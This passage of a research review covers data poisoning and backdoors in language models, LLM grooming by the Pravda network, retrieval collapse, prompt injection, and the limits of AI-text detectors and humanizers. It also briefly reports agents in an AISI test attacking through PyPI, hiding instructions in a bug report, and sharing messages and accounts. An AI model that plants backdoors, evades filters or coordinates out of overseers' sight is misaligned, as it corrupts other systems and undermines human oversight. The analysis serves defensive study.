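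Developers have trained models successfully on synthetic data they chose, but this is only partly reassuring about the AI text that crawlers collect, which arrives unlabelled and usually unchecked. A simple estimate of its effect assumes that a model learns nothing from such text and isn't harmed by it. If it made up 24% of a collection, roughly the share Visokay and colleagues estimate for the web, a developer would need about 1.3 times as much text to get the same amount of human writing. The effect would be worse if the AI text did harm and milder if some of it was useful.

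These papers offer little direct evidence from developers. The closest comes from Suresh, of Google Research, and colleagues. They conclude that forgetting "takes a long time", but they studied textbook distributions and do not discuss Google's own training data.

On this evidence, ordinary contamination is unlikely to make the largest models collapse as dramatically as OPT-125m did. Their developers can keep the older text, choose among newer sources and go back to an earlier model if a new one is worse. A gradual loss of rare knowledge is more plausible, and average test scores might not reveal it. Suppose a fact appears in 50 of every million real documents and AI text never mentions it. Once AI text makes up nine tenths of the collection, the fact appears in five documents per million, even though nobody has deleted anything.

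Old archives also go out of date. The results on accumulation assume that the original data stay correct. An archive from 2021 contains almost no AI text, but it also has nothing about a law passed or a disease discovered in 2026. Human and AI writing on recent subjects have been mixed from the beginning, so there is no clean earlier stock to preserve. Languages and specialities with little human writing have a similar problem, because a modest amount of AI text can exceed the human text.

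All of this research concerns models that people trained and text that people asked for, so applying it to an AI outside human control is an extrapolation. The mechanism does not depend on who published the text, but flooding the web with ordinary prose would probably be a poor way to damage an established developer. It would do more harm to newcomers without old archives. Shumailov and colleagues predicted a "first mover advantage" for those who collected their data early, and in this respect humans' existing resources do protect them. An unaligned AI training its own successors would also need real data, because successors trained only on its output would collapse in the same way.

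## Planting content for AI systems to learn or retrieve

Flooding the web with ordinary prose may do little harm to an established developer, but much smaller amounts of carefully chosen text can change how a model behaves. Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that models trained on it act as the planter wants. It threatens Christiano's assumption that humans will have AI systems as capable as the unaligned one and loyal to their users. If an outsider can alter those systems by publishing text, humans could own 99% of the computers and still run models that partly serve someone else.

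### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker's success in poisoning a model depends on the number of documents planted in its training text, not their share of that text. Researchers had assumed that the share mattered, which would make large models harder to poison because they learn from more text. The team, which included researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. These were meant to teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The behaviour here was producing gibberish.

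The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly one in every 620,000 that the largest model was trained on. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution.

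A developer's wealth therefore helps less against planted text than one might expect. Doubling the training data is expensive for the developer, but it doesn't add to the planter's work, and it creates more places to plant text.

The backdoor was crude. It did not make a model lie or help an attacker, and most users would never type the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour in models far smaller than today's largest, so it may not hold for other behaviours or larger models.

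### What survives later training

After a model has learned from general text, developers post-train it on selected examples and feedback so that it answers questions and refuses harmful requests. This material usually comes from private collections that outsiders can't easily reach. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether clean post-training removes a backdoor that came from the web. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. When the trigger appeared, a backdoored agent could run the attacker's commands on the user's machine.

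The backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. With a trigger that could occur naturally on the target's computer, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. An unusual trigger, which the attacker would have to put in front of the agent, worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model. Counting one success in 32 tries can make the attack look more reliable than it is, since an agent with an 8% chance of running the command on each try would score about 93%, but a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times. Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability, so those tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

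The main experiments behind these results poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents in Souly's gibberish backdoor. The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model when only 0.0005% of the tokens were poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly's amount. Richer behaviours may therefore need more text to work reliably, but not an impossible amount.

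Planted opinions seem to last less well. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these passages made up 0.1% of the text, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without them. After instruction training, this 19-point gap shrank to 2.6 points. With only a hundredth as much planted text, the gap after instruction training was 2.3 points, so part of the remaining gap may be noise. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

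Larger models thus retained the backdoor better than smaller ones but lost more of the opinion. The contrast may partly reflect the fact that the studies measured different things. Another possible explanation is that post-training changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including which company it recommends, but doesn't correct its response to the trigger because the trigger never appears during that training. If so, poisoning is better suited to hidden sabotage than to mass persuasion.

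### Getting text into the training data

A planter outside the company must first get text past the crawlers and filters that developers use. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted under somebody else's web page would get through. They looked at pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments with planted ones on their own copies, and ran the result through the tools used to build an open training collection, Dolma 3. The chance of inclusion is the product of three numbers:

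chance that a page has comments × chance that the extracted text keeps them × chance that the page passes the filters = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

At that rate, someone who wanted 250 comments in the collection would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. But 250 may not be enough, because the comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas Souly's planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues also did not post on real sites, many of which may block automated comments, and other developers may filter more strictly. They point out that 0.13% of documents would exceed Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but reaching that share would require trying every page in the crawl.

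Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two thirds of planted claims, presumably because a claim keeps its meaning when reworded. Models for languages with little text online are more exposed, since planted text can make up a larger share of the available material.

Poisoning training data seems to cost little. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions, would cost about $60. An AI system outside human control would need internet access and time, but no access to the developer's computers. Researchers planted the text in all of these experiments, so the claim that an unaligned AI would do this, or would succeed against a leading developer,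 is an extrapolation.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could in principle notice a planted opinion or trigger, but not the preferences passed on through subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, then train a second model, the student, on the numbers. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before.

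One explanation is that each of a model's weights affects several behaviours. An instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and a student that adjusts its weights to pick the same numbers also becomes more likely to favour cats. In earlier work that Nief and colleagues cite, the effect disappeared when training skipped the tokens on which teacher and student would have chosen differently.

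This explanation suggests that the effect depends on teacher and student having similar starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues found it chiefly when both came from the same starting model. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The models in some pairs differed in size, and those in others came from different model families. Developers therefore can't rely on a different starting model for protection.

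Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. In their experiments it appeared only with LoRA, a form of training that uses less computing power because it leaves a model's weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instruction that a model receives before each conversation. In one test, about 50% of a student's answers mentioned wolves when this instruction matched the one used in training, but only 13% when they removed it. They could not check whether the strongest original results, on OpenAI's models, also depended on LoRA, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

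A model may still carry a trait that it no longer shows. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait persisted through ten generations of models, each trained on the previous one's filtered output. A tenth-generation student showed no sign of the trait once the researchers removed its usual instruction. But when they added the student's acquired internal change to an untreated model, that model showed the trait even without the instruction.

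*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, a training method that keeps the student model close to its original state early in training. In models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the method greatly reduced the transfer of traits while preserving much of what the student was supposed to learn.

The main danger is probably to developers who deliberately train one model on another's output. Nief and colleagues gave each student model 10,000 examples from a single teacher, whereas a web crawl mixes text from many authors, which may dilute any one model's influence. If a developer unknowingly used an unaligned model as a teacher, its traits might pass to the student without anyone planning it, but this extrapolates from results on harmless preferences, such as those for animals.

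### Text about AI misbehaviour

Models also learn from what people write about AI, including reports of agents that lied or broke out of tests. These descriptions could teach models to misbehave. Hu and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. They compared two ways of planting a backdoor, which is a behaviour set off by a trigger. One used conversations that acted out the behaviour, and the other used ordinary prose stating as fact what a system does when the trigger appears. The prose worked better in most of their comparisons. A model can therefore learn a behaviour from a description without seeing an example of it.

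Hu's documents all stated one specific rule, in many different settings, and the researchers measured whether the agent followed that rule, not whether it became less honest in general. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a novel about a treacherous robot makes models treacherous. Nief and colleagues cite separate work in which training on a narrow task made models misbehave much more broadly. But that experiment began with training on a task, and accounts of misbehaviour may have a weaker effect or none. People also need these accounts to find out what AI systems have done, so suppressing them would do harm.

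### The Pravda network

Planted text can also reach a chatbot's users through retrieval, with no change to the model. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites run by people. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network has about 150 sites, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing their own.

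The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably aimed at machines. Its researchers explain in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that they coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of content so that language models learn or retrieve it. Schroeder and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the network from its duplicated articles, poor design and low human traffic. The Decoder reports that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. These signs are reasonable evidence of intent but not proof, since a network that simply failed to attract readers would look much the same.

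In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories from a Russian disinformation network. The chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

A second audit, in April 2025, reached a very different result. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published by the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each in Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four of those 34 used the Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation,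 though about a third of them presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safeguards, and for counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation. Their own audit was small and used only English, and it repeated prompts four times, which adds less information than asking four different ones. Both audits began with known falsehoods, so neither percentage measures how often ordinary users encounter such claims. Both also tested chatbots that are now well out of date.

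The second audit attributes the Pravda citations to data voids, topics with so little reliable material that planted material dominates the results. Suppose a chatbot reads the ten most relevant pages it can find. Twenty planted pages about a major election have to compete with thousands of news reports, but twenty about an invented scandal at an obscure laboratory may fill all ten places. Pravda citations appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow prompts on such little-covered topics. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced them across many subjects.

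That is good evidence that the network had not saturated the web, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A data void explains how a planted story reaches an answer, but somebody still had to plant the story. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create voids on purpose. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids, and Lawfare describes how a story repeated across fringe outlets can fill one. The Mythos 5 agent that attacked through PyPI exploited a similar gap, a package name that nobody had registered.

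Neither audit shows that the propaganda changed the models themselves. A link to a live page is evidence of retrieval, and according to Meduza, NewsGuard also described the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms of AI agents could flood the web with invented discussion and embed false stories in the next generation of models. That is a projection. Planted opinions faded in Graf's experiments, which is some reason to doubt it, although those models were small.

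### Answers built from AI-written pages

Chatbots already cite a good deal of machine-written text that nobody planted to deceive them. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools. They ran a detector on the cited pages they could read, and it classed about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Of the pages classed as AI-generated, 97% were outside the 25 most-cited domains, which fits the earlier finding that AI text is most common on poorly connected sites.

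The true share may be higher, because the detector missed 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. It flagged none of 200 human texts. Correcting for these error rates with the Rogan–Gladen method raises the estimate from 16% to about 23%. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the pages were accurate.

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) found a much larger share, with a different detector classing 42.7% of ChatGPT's references in June 2026 as wholly or partly AI-written. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the search-marketing firm. Most of their questions asked for the best product, business or place of some kind, and marketers have a reason to target such questions. The share was 27.5% on more general questions, so the choice of questions explains some of the gap between the two studies.

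Druck and Smith focus on what happens when a model retrieves its own writing. They collected real references for 1,019 questions and had a model answer each question ten times. The model then expanded one or more answers into articles, which were made available as references, and the process was repeated for up to 30 rounds. If the answers to a question could be compared as lists, they counted it as collapsed when all ten named the same things. Otherwise, they counted it as collapsed when every pair of answers they checked said essentially the same thing. By this standard, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. None collapsed in a control without self-written articles.

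GPT-5.2 at first gave varied lists when asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a video site. After five rounds, every answer named the same people. One streamer who had appeared in half the answers now appeared in all of them, while another who had often appeared was no longer named. The final names differed between runs, so they partly reflected chance.

This resembles model collapse, but it needs no retraining and can start with a single article. After one self-written article replaced one of the original references, 22.8% of the questions about products, people and the like had collapsed, up from about 3%. The figure was 28.7% when self-written articles replaced all the references. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human ones, partly because its own articles answered the question more directly. But even among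 references that the researchers' AI judge gave top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited its own almost three times as often as the others.

The simulations probably exaggerate the danger. In them, only the model published anything new, and each article answered the exact question the model would be asked again. Commercial search tools may also remove near-duplicates. Druck and Smith say they have not shown that the effect is already happening. If it were, answers would become narrower but not necessarily false. The finding could still help someone planting content if models favour anything that resembles their own writing, but the experiments did not establish whether the style or the content attracted the citations.

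Some pages contain instructions meant to steer AI agents. An agent may follow these instructions, which are sometimes invisible to human visitors, as if its user had given them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In AISI's test, the Mythos 5 agent tried it by hiding instructions in a bug report. Injected instructions can make an agent act immediately, so they can do damage before anyone reads a false answer.

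### How the two routes compare

| | Training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Until a developer trains and releases a new model | Until a search tool finds the page |
| Persistence | As long as people use the model, unless later training removes the effect | As long as the page stays available and ranks well |
| Amount of planted text | 250 documents for a simple backdoor, far more for a reliable attack through an agent | Five documents per question in one laboratory attack |
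| Repair | Further training, a return to an older model, or retraining | Removing or blocking the page |

The laboratory attack in the last column, which *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites, succeeded more than 90% of the time, but it put the documents directly into the collection that the model searched. On the open web, an attacker must also get the pages to rank highly in search results, which is easy in a data void but hard on a popular subject. The attacker also has to do more work for each additional question they want to influence, whereas a single backdoor can affect every user who triggers it.

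Planted content is easier to remove from retrieval than from training because it is usually visible. A cited page has an address, and blocking it takes effect at the next search, although a network of 150 sites can offer the same story elsewhere. A developer may not know that training data has been poisoned, since a backdoored model passes ordinary tests. Even after finding the backdoor, the developer would have to identify the documents responsible, or a later model could learn from them again after the next crawl. Crawlers also collect pages planted for retrieval, which may end up in later training data.

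An unaligned AI that expected people to find it would have a particular reason to target training data rather than retrieval, because a backdoor in a widely used model could remain after the AI and the web pages it planted were gone.

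## Filtering by content

Anyone who wants to keep planted material away from their staff or models needs a boundary filter, and the simplest kind checks only each page's content. Most researchers who study such filters try to detect whether a language model wrote the text. This is easier to study than whether the text is honest, because researchers can generate AI text themselves and compare it with writing from before ChatGPT.

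### How well any detector could do

A detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. Researchers often summarise its performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

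Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the AUROC has a ceiling, which depends on how much AI writing differs from human writing. They measure the difference by the total variation distance, or TV. For any set of texts, such as all those containing the word "tapestry", one can compare the probability that an AI text belongs to the set with the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest gap between these probabilities for any possible set. It is 0 if AI and people write in exactly the same way, and 1 if they never produce the same text. For every detector,

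AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.2, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

The texts that a detector flags are one possible set, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. If it wrongly flags a share *x* of human texts, it catches at most *x* + TV of the AI texts, capped at 1. The AUROC is the average share caught as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and averaging these limits gives the formula. By the same reasoning, a detector can catch 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if TV is at least 0.89.

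The theorem does not determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues expected it to shrink as models improved, and found that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human web text than smaller ones. More recent evidence suggests that TV has stayed large for at least one kind of writing. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models released between June 2023 and August 2026 rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. A detector trained on one model's rewrites typically caught 99.9% of that model's other rewrites while wrongly flagging 1% of human abstracts. For a typical model, TV must therefore be about 0.99. But nobody had trained these models to write like the original scientists, and a model trained to do so might come much closer to their writing.

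In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied to Sadasivan that a filter can often judge several texts together. If a phrase appears in 60% of an AI's posts and 40% of a person's, and nothing else distinguishes them, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2 and a judgment based on one post is wrong 40% of the time. A filter that checks whether most of an account's posts contain the phrase is wrong about 15% of the time with 25 posts and about 2% of the time with 101.

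Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of texts needed to detect AI writing grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between AI and human writing. Halving that distance therefore quadruples the number of texts needed. In one of their experiments, judging two passages together instead of one raised a simple detector's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Longer texts also help because they give the detector more evidence.

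This reply works only if the filter can group texts by author. It would help against an account with a long history, but much less against an AI that posts once under each of ten thousand names.

### What current detectors catch

Commercial detectors are very accurate on undisguised AI text. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 passages that established writers had published before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. Epoch AI also had three leading models write 297 passages from short prompts, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. No detector missed more than two of these.

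Pangram and GPTZero also caught all 200 newly generated texts in a test by Allaham and Diakopoulos. But the detector in their audit of AI search tools missed nearly a third of articles from known machine-written sites. Results on newly generated texts may therefore overstate how much a filter would catch on the web.

Free detectors are less reliable. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) let a detector's user set a "policy cap", the highest error rate they will accept. Only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5% without losing accuracy. BFI's research brief of the same title (2025) reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text. Results on test collections may also not hold on the web. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human text in such collections, but its false-alarm rate on English-only web pages was 4.5%.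 A commercial version, Pangram 4, wrongly flagged two of 20,100 old web pages, though it missed about 29% of non-English AI test texts.

The best detectors also disagree with each other fairly often. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had classed as AI-written. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, so at least one of them must have been wrong about each of these. In 108 of those cases, Pangram classed the article as AI-written and GPTZero did not.

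New models are a recurring problem for detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors only on rewrites by a company's earlier models, then tested them on rewrites by its next one. The detectors caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new models. But they caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that anyone can download. The vocabulary of these two models had changed the most from their predecessors'. Pangram also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although it had wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts.

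Training detectors on every model did not fully solve this. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors together, one for each model, they caught nearly everything but wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own false alarms. A single detector trained on all 23 models kept false alarms near 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. An AI outside human control might run a privately altered model whose writing no detector company had collected. Its writing could then be at least as hard to detect as Muse-Glimmer's was at first, though this is an extrapolation.

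Detectors also flag text that people wrote and AI edited. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model improve the prose of abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts and GPTZero 38%, though neither had flagged any of the originals. The model could do more than correct grammar, but people had done the research and written the first version. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found a similar problem with peer reviews that people wrote and AI polished. Some detectors have a "mixed" label for such cases, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting those labels as AI use made false alarms on old essays much more common.

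Institutions are already acting on these scores. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, a leading computer science conference screened one track in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, without review. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it, though the author denies using AI.

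### Disguised text

A model can evade detection by imitating a particular writer. When Epoch AI showed models five passages by an author and asked them for a new one in the same style, the three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the new passages. They did worst on scientific writing, where they missed about a quarter. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Programs called humanizers, which rewrite AI text so that detectors take it for human writing, are even more effective. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written abstracts through one, Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of them. A dishonest author who paid for a humanizer was therefore much less likely to be flagged than an honest one who used AI to polish a draft.

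Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, disguised AI rewrites of 92 passages from American government agencies using a humanizer that anyone can download. They set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of the human originals. Four detectors, none of them a leading commercial one, caught 5% to 20% of the disguised passages. Jev, a general-purpose model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question, caught 57% when asked who had produced the text. At a more natural threshold, flagging any text it rated more likely AI than human, Jev flagged 24% of the human passages.

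Disguising a text can also make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues found that each of 11 commercial humanizers changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wordings, but ten of the 11 tools still altered numbers or names in at least a fifth of documents. Filters could therefore add errors to the commons if they lead people to humanize accurate AI text. The downloadable humanizer lost less than 3% of numbers, so a polluter that wanted to keep its details intact could use that one.

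Developers can make their models' text easier to detect by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate for one such watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%, though the tests used older models. An unaligned AI could also use a model that never had a watermark.

The same paper shows how to make a detector flag honest writers' work. The researchers took a human passage that a detector had mistaken for AI text and placed it at the start of other human passages, which made detection much less accurate. A polluter might similarly get a reliable page blocked by adding a paragraph to it, for example on a wiki anyone can edit.

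People commissioned all the AI text in these experiments. An unaligned AI could use the same methods to disguise its text. It would have more reason to do so than most businesses that now publish AI text in bulk, because few of their readers check whether AI wrote it.

### What gets through a filter

Three examples with assumed error rates show how these figures would affect a filter.

Suppose first that AI wrote 24% of pages, and that a filter blocks 90% of AI-written pages (its sensitivity) and admits 98% of human-written ones (its specificity), losing the other 2%. Of 10,000 pages, AI wrote 2,400 and humans wrote 7,600. The filter admits 240 of the AI-written pages and 7,448 of the human-written ones, so AI wrote about 3% of the pages it admits. The table compares this filter with two others whose rates come from the measurements above.

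| Filter | Sensitivity | Specificity | AI share of admitted pages | Human pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 90% | 98% | 3% | 2% |
| Open Pangram's rates for English-only web pages | 73% | 95.5% | 8% | 4.5% |
| Commercial detector, all AI pages humanized | 4% | 100% | 23% | None |

The filter in the last row blocks no human pages, but it also achieves almost nothing.

The second example concerns something much rarer than AI text. Suppose one page in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter for harmful pages has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, which is probably generous. Of a million pages, 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 99 of them. It also blocks 9,999 harmless pages, so about 99 of every 100 blocked pages are harmless. The filter might still suit a developer who can spare 1% of its data, but it would be a terrible basis for accusing anyone. Reviewing the blocked pages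 by hand, at ten minutes each, would take nearly 1,700 hours.

A second filter with the same accuracy could recheck the blocked pages and leave about 98 harmful and 100 harmless ones blocked, provided its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's. Visokay and colleagues found that two detectors' false alarms were nearly unrelated. Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million old English-language pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. However, the two tended to miss the same AI texts, and the overlap was greater between Open Pangram and Pangram 4, which come from the same company. Adding detectors may therefore do more to prevent false alarms than to catch what the first one missed.

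In the third example, someone wants to get 250 planted documents, the number that gave Souly's models a simple backdoor, past a filter that catches 99%. Since one in 100 gets through, the planter needs about 25,000. That takes 100 times as much work, and that many similar documents are much easier to notice. But the planter may be able to test drafts on a copy of the filter and publish only those that pass. The 99% catch rate would then apply to the drafts rather than the published documents, so publishing 250 could be enough.

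Developers have some advantages when they remove unwanted training data. They can use a strict filter because leaving out a page doesn't accuse anyone of anything, and they can remove duplicates or limit how much they take from one site. If a stricter setting caught 99.9% of planted documents, a planter without access to the filter would need to plant 250,000 to get 250 through.

Filtering by content requires developers to know what to look for. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't search for it, and the poisoned documents may look like ordinary prose. Subliminal learning is even harder to prevent, because traits passed from one model to another even after researchers had discarded everything except lists of numbers.

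A developer can leave descriptions of AI misbehaviour out of training data without taking them off the web, so people could still read about past incidents. But a model that had never seen these descriptions might be worse at recognising the same tricks in the web pages it reads later.

### Misleading people with true statements

Even a perfect detector of AI text would not detect manipulation, because it identifies only whether an AI wrote the text. Checking each statement for accuracy is closer to what a filter needs to do, but it still misses true statements chosen to mislead.

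Suppose that 20 of 100 new medicines work, and that patients take a medicine only if it has at least an even chance of working. Without further information, they take none. An honest reviewer would recommend the 20 that work. A reviewer who earns money from every sale also recommends 20 that don't work but happened to do well in one of several trials, and describes that trial accurately each time. Half of the 40 recommended medicines work, so patients take all 40, even if they know exactly how the reviewer chooses. They gain nothing on average, because even odds are their break-even point.

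Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. In their standard model, one party decides in advance what it will reveal in each situation, and the other draws correct conclusions from what it sees. A filter that read the 40 reviews one at a time would find no false statements. To find the problem, it would need the trials the reviews left out, which may not be public.

### AI systems as readers

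An AI system that reads on someone's behalf could look for those trials, compare sources, summarise what they agree on and warn about what they leave out. There is some evidence that AI systems can be useful in this role. Conversations with AI corrected false beliefs in experiments by Costello and colleagues, and most of the chatbot answers that cited Pravda sites in Alyukov's audit warned readers about the claim.

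AI systems also seem able to check facts when they have a reliable original to compare with. Wang and colleagues used a program to find details that humanizers had altered by comparing each text with its source. They then had OpenAI's Codex audit the program on 20 pairs of texts. Codex agreed with 26 of the 31 changes the program had flagged and found two it had missed. No human checked the results, so the program and Codex could share mistakes. This task is also easier than most fact-checking, because someone reading a news report about a distant war, for example, has no trusted original to compare it with.

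Models may be able to detect dishonest behaviour too. Wang and colleagues cite work by Guo and colleagues, who asked Jev one general question to detect ten kinds of AI misalignment on 44 benchmarks. The median AUROC was 0.886, so on a typical benchmark Jev would rank a bad example above a good one about 89% of the time. This ranking is useful for deciding what to examine first, but if bad examples were as rare as one in 10,000, most alarms would be false.

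These readers might have biases of their own. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) proved in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can sometimes get nearly the benefit of an unbiased AI by consulting several biased ones. The main condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals, plus or minus a constant, comes close to the user's own.

For example, suppose drug A would do a patient 6 units of good and drug B would do 8. Each drug's maker supplies an AI that wants the patient to do well but values a sale of its own drug at 3 extra units. The first AI values A at 9 and B at 8, while the second values A at 6 and B at 11. Their average is 7.5 for A and 9.5 for B. Each average is 1.5 more than the patient's value, so the biases cancel when the drugs are compared, even though the first AI would rather recommend the worse drug.

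Competition can then protect the patient. If the AIs' advice led her to choose A, the second AI would gain by offering honest advice and winning her over. More generally, when the average of the AIs' goals matches the user's, any change that makes the user better off also makes at least one AI better off, and that AI has a reason to offer it. The bad advice therefore would not last in equilibrium, where no AI can do better by changing its own behaviour.

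Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result. If the user consults all the AIs and makes the best possible use of their advice, the result holds whenever a perfectly aligned AI could have led her to the best choice. If she instead reports her views honestly and usually, but not always, chooses what seems best, the result also requires that an aligned AI could have taught her roughly how good each option is. If she tests all the AIs and then relies only on the best one, neither condition is needed, but she must be able to measure how well each AI serves her.

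The AIs' biases must still offset each other. Suppose exercise would do the patient 8.3 units of good, which is better than either drug, but earns nobody a commission. The average of the two AIs' values is 8.3 for exercise and 9.5 for drug B, so averaging now leads to the wrong choice. No other weighting puts exercise first, because drug B scores higher unless the first AI gets at least 90% of the weight, and then drug A does. To test whether suitable weightings exist in practice, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 reworded versions of a prompt. A weighted average matched the target judgments much better than any single version did. But the target judgments came from a language model standing in for a human, and rewording a prompt may produce more varied errors than different companies training on the same web pages would.

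That shared training is the main reason for doubt. If planted text had biased many models in the same direction, consulting more of them would add little because their errors would be correlated. An AI reader can also pick up hidden instructions from the page it is supposed to check, or carry a backdoor that its users have never triggered. The theory assumes that the AIs don't coordinate, but the agents in AISI's test left each other messages and shared accounts. Even an honest AI would pass on false information if all its sources were polluted.

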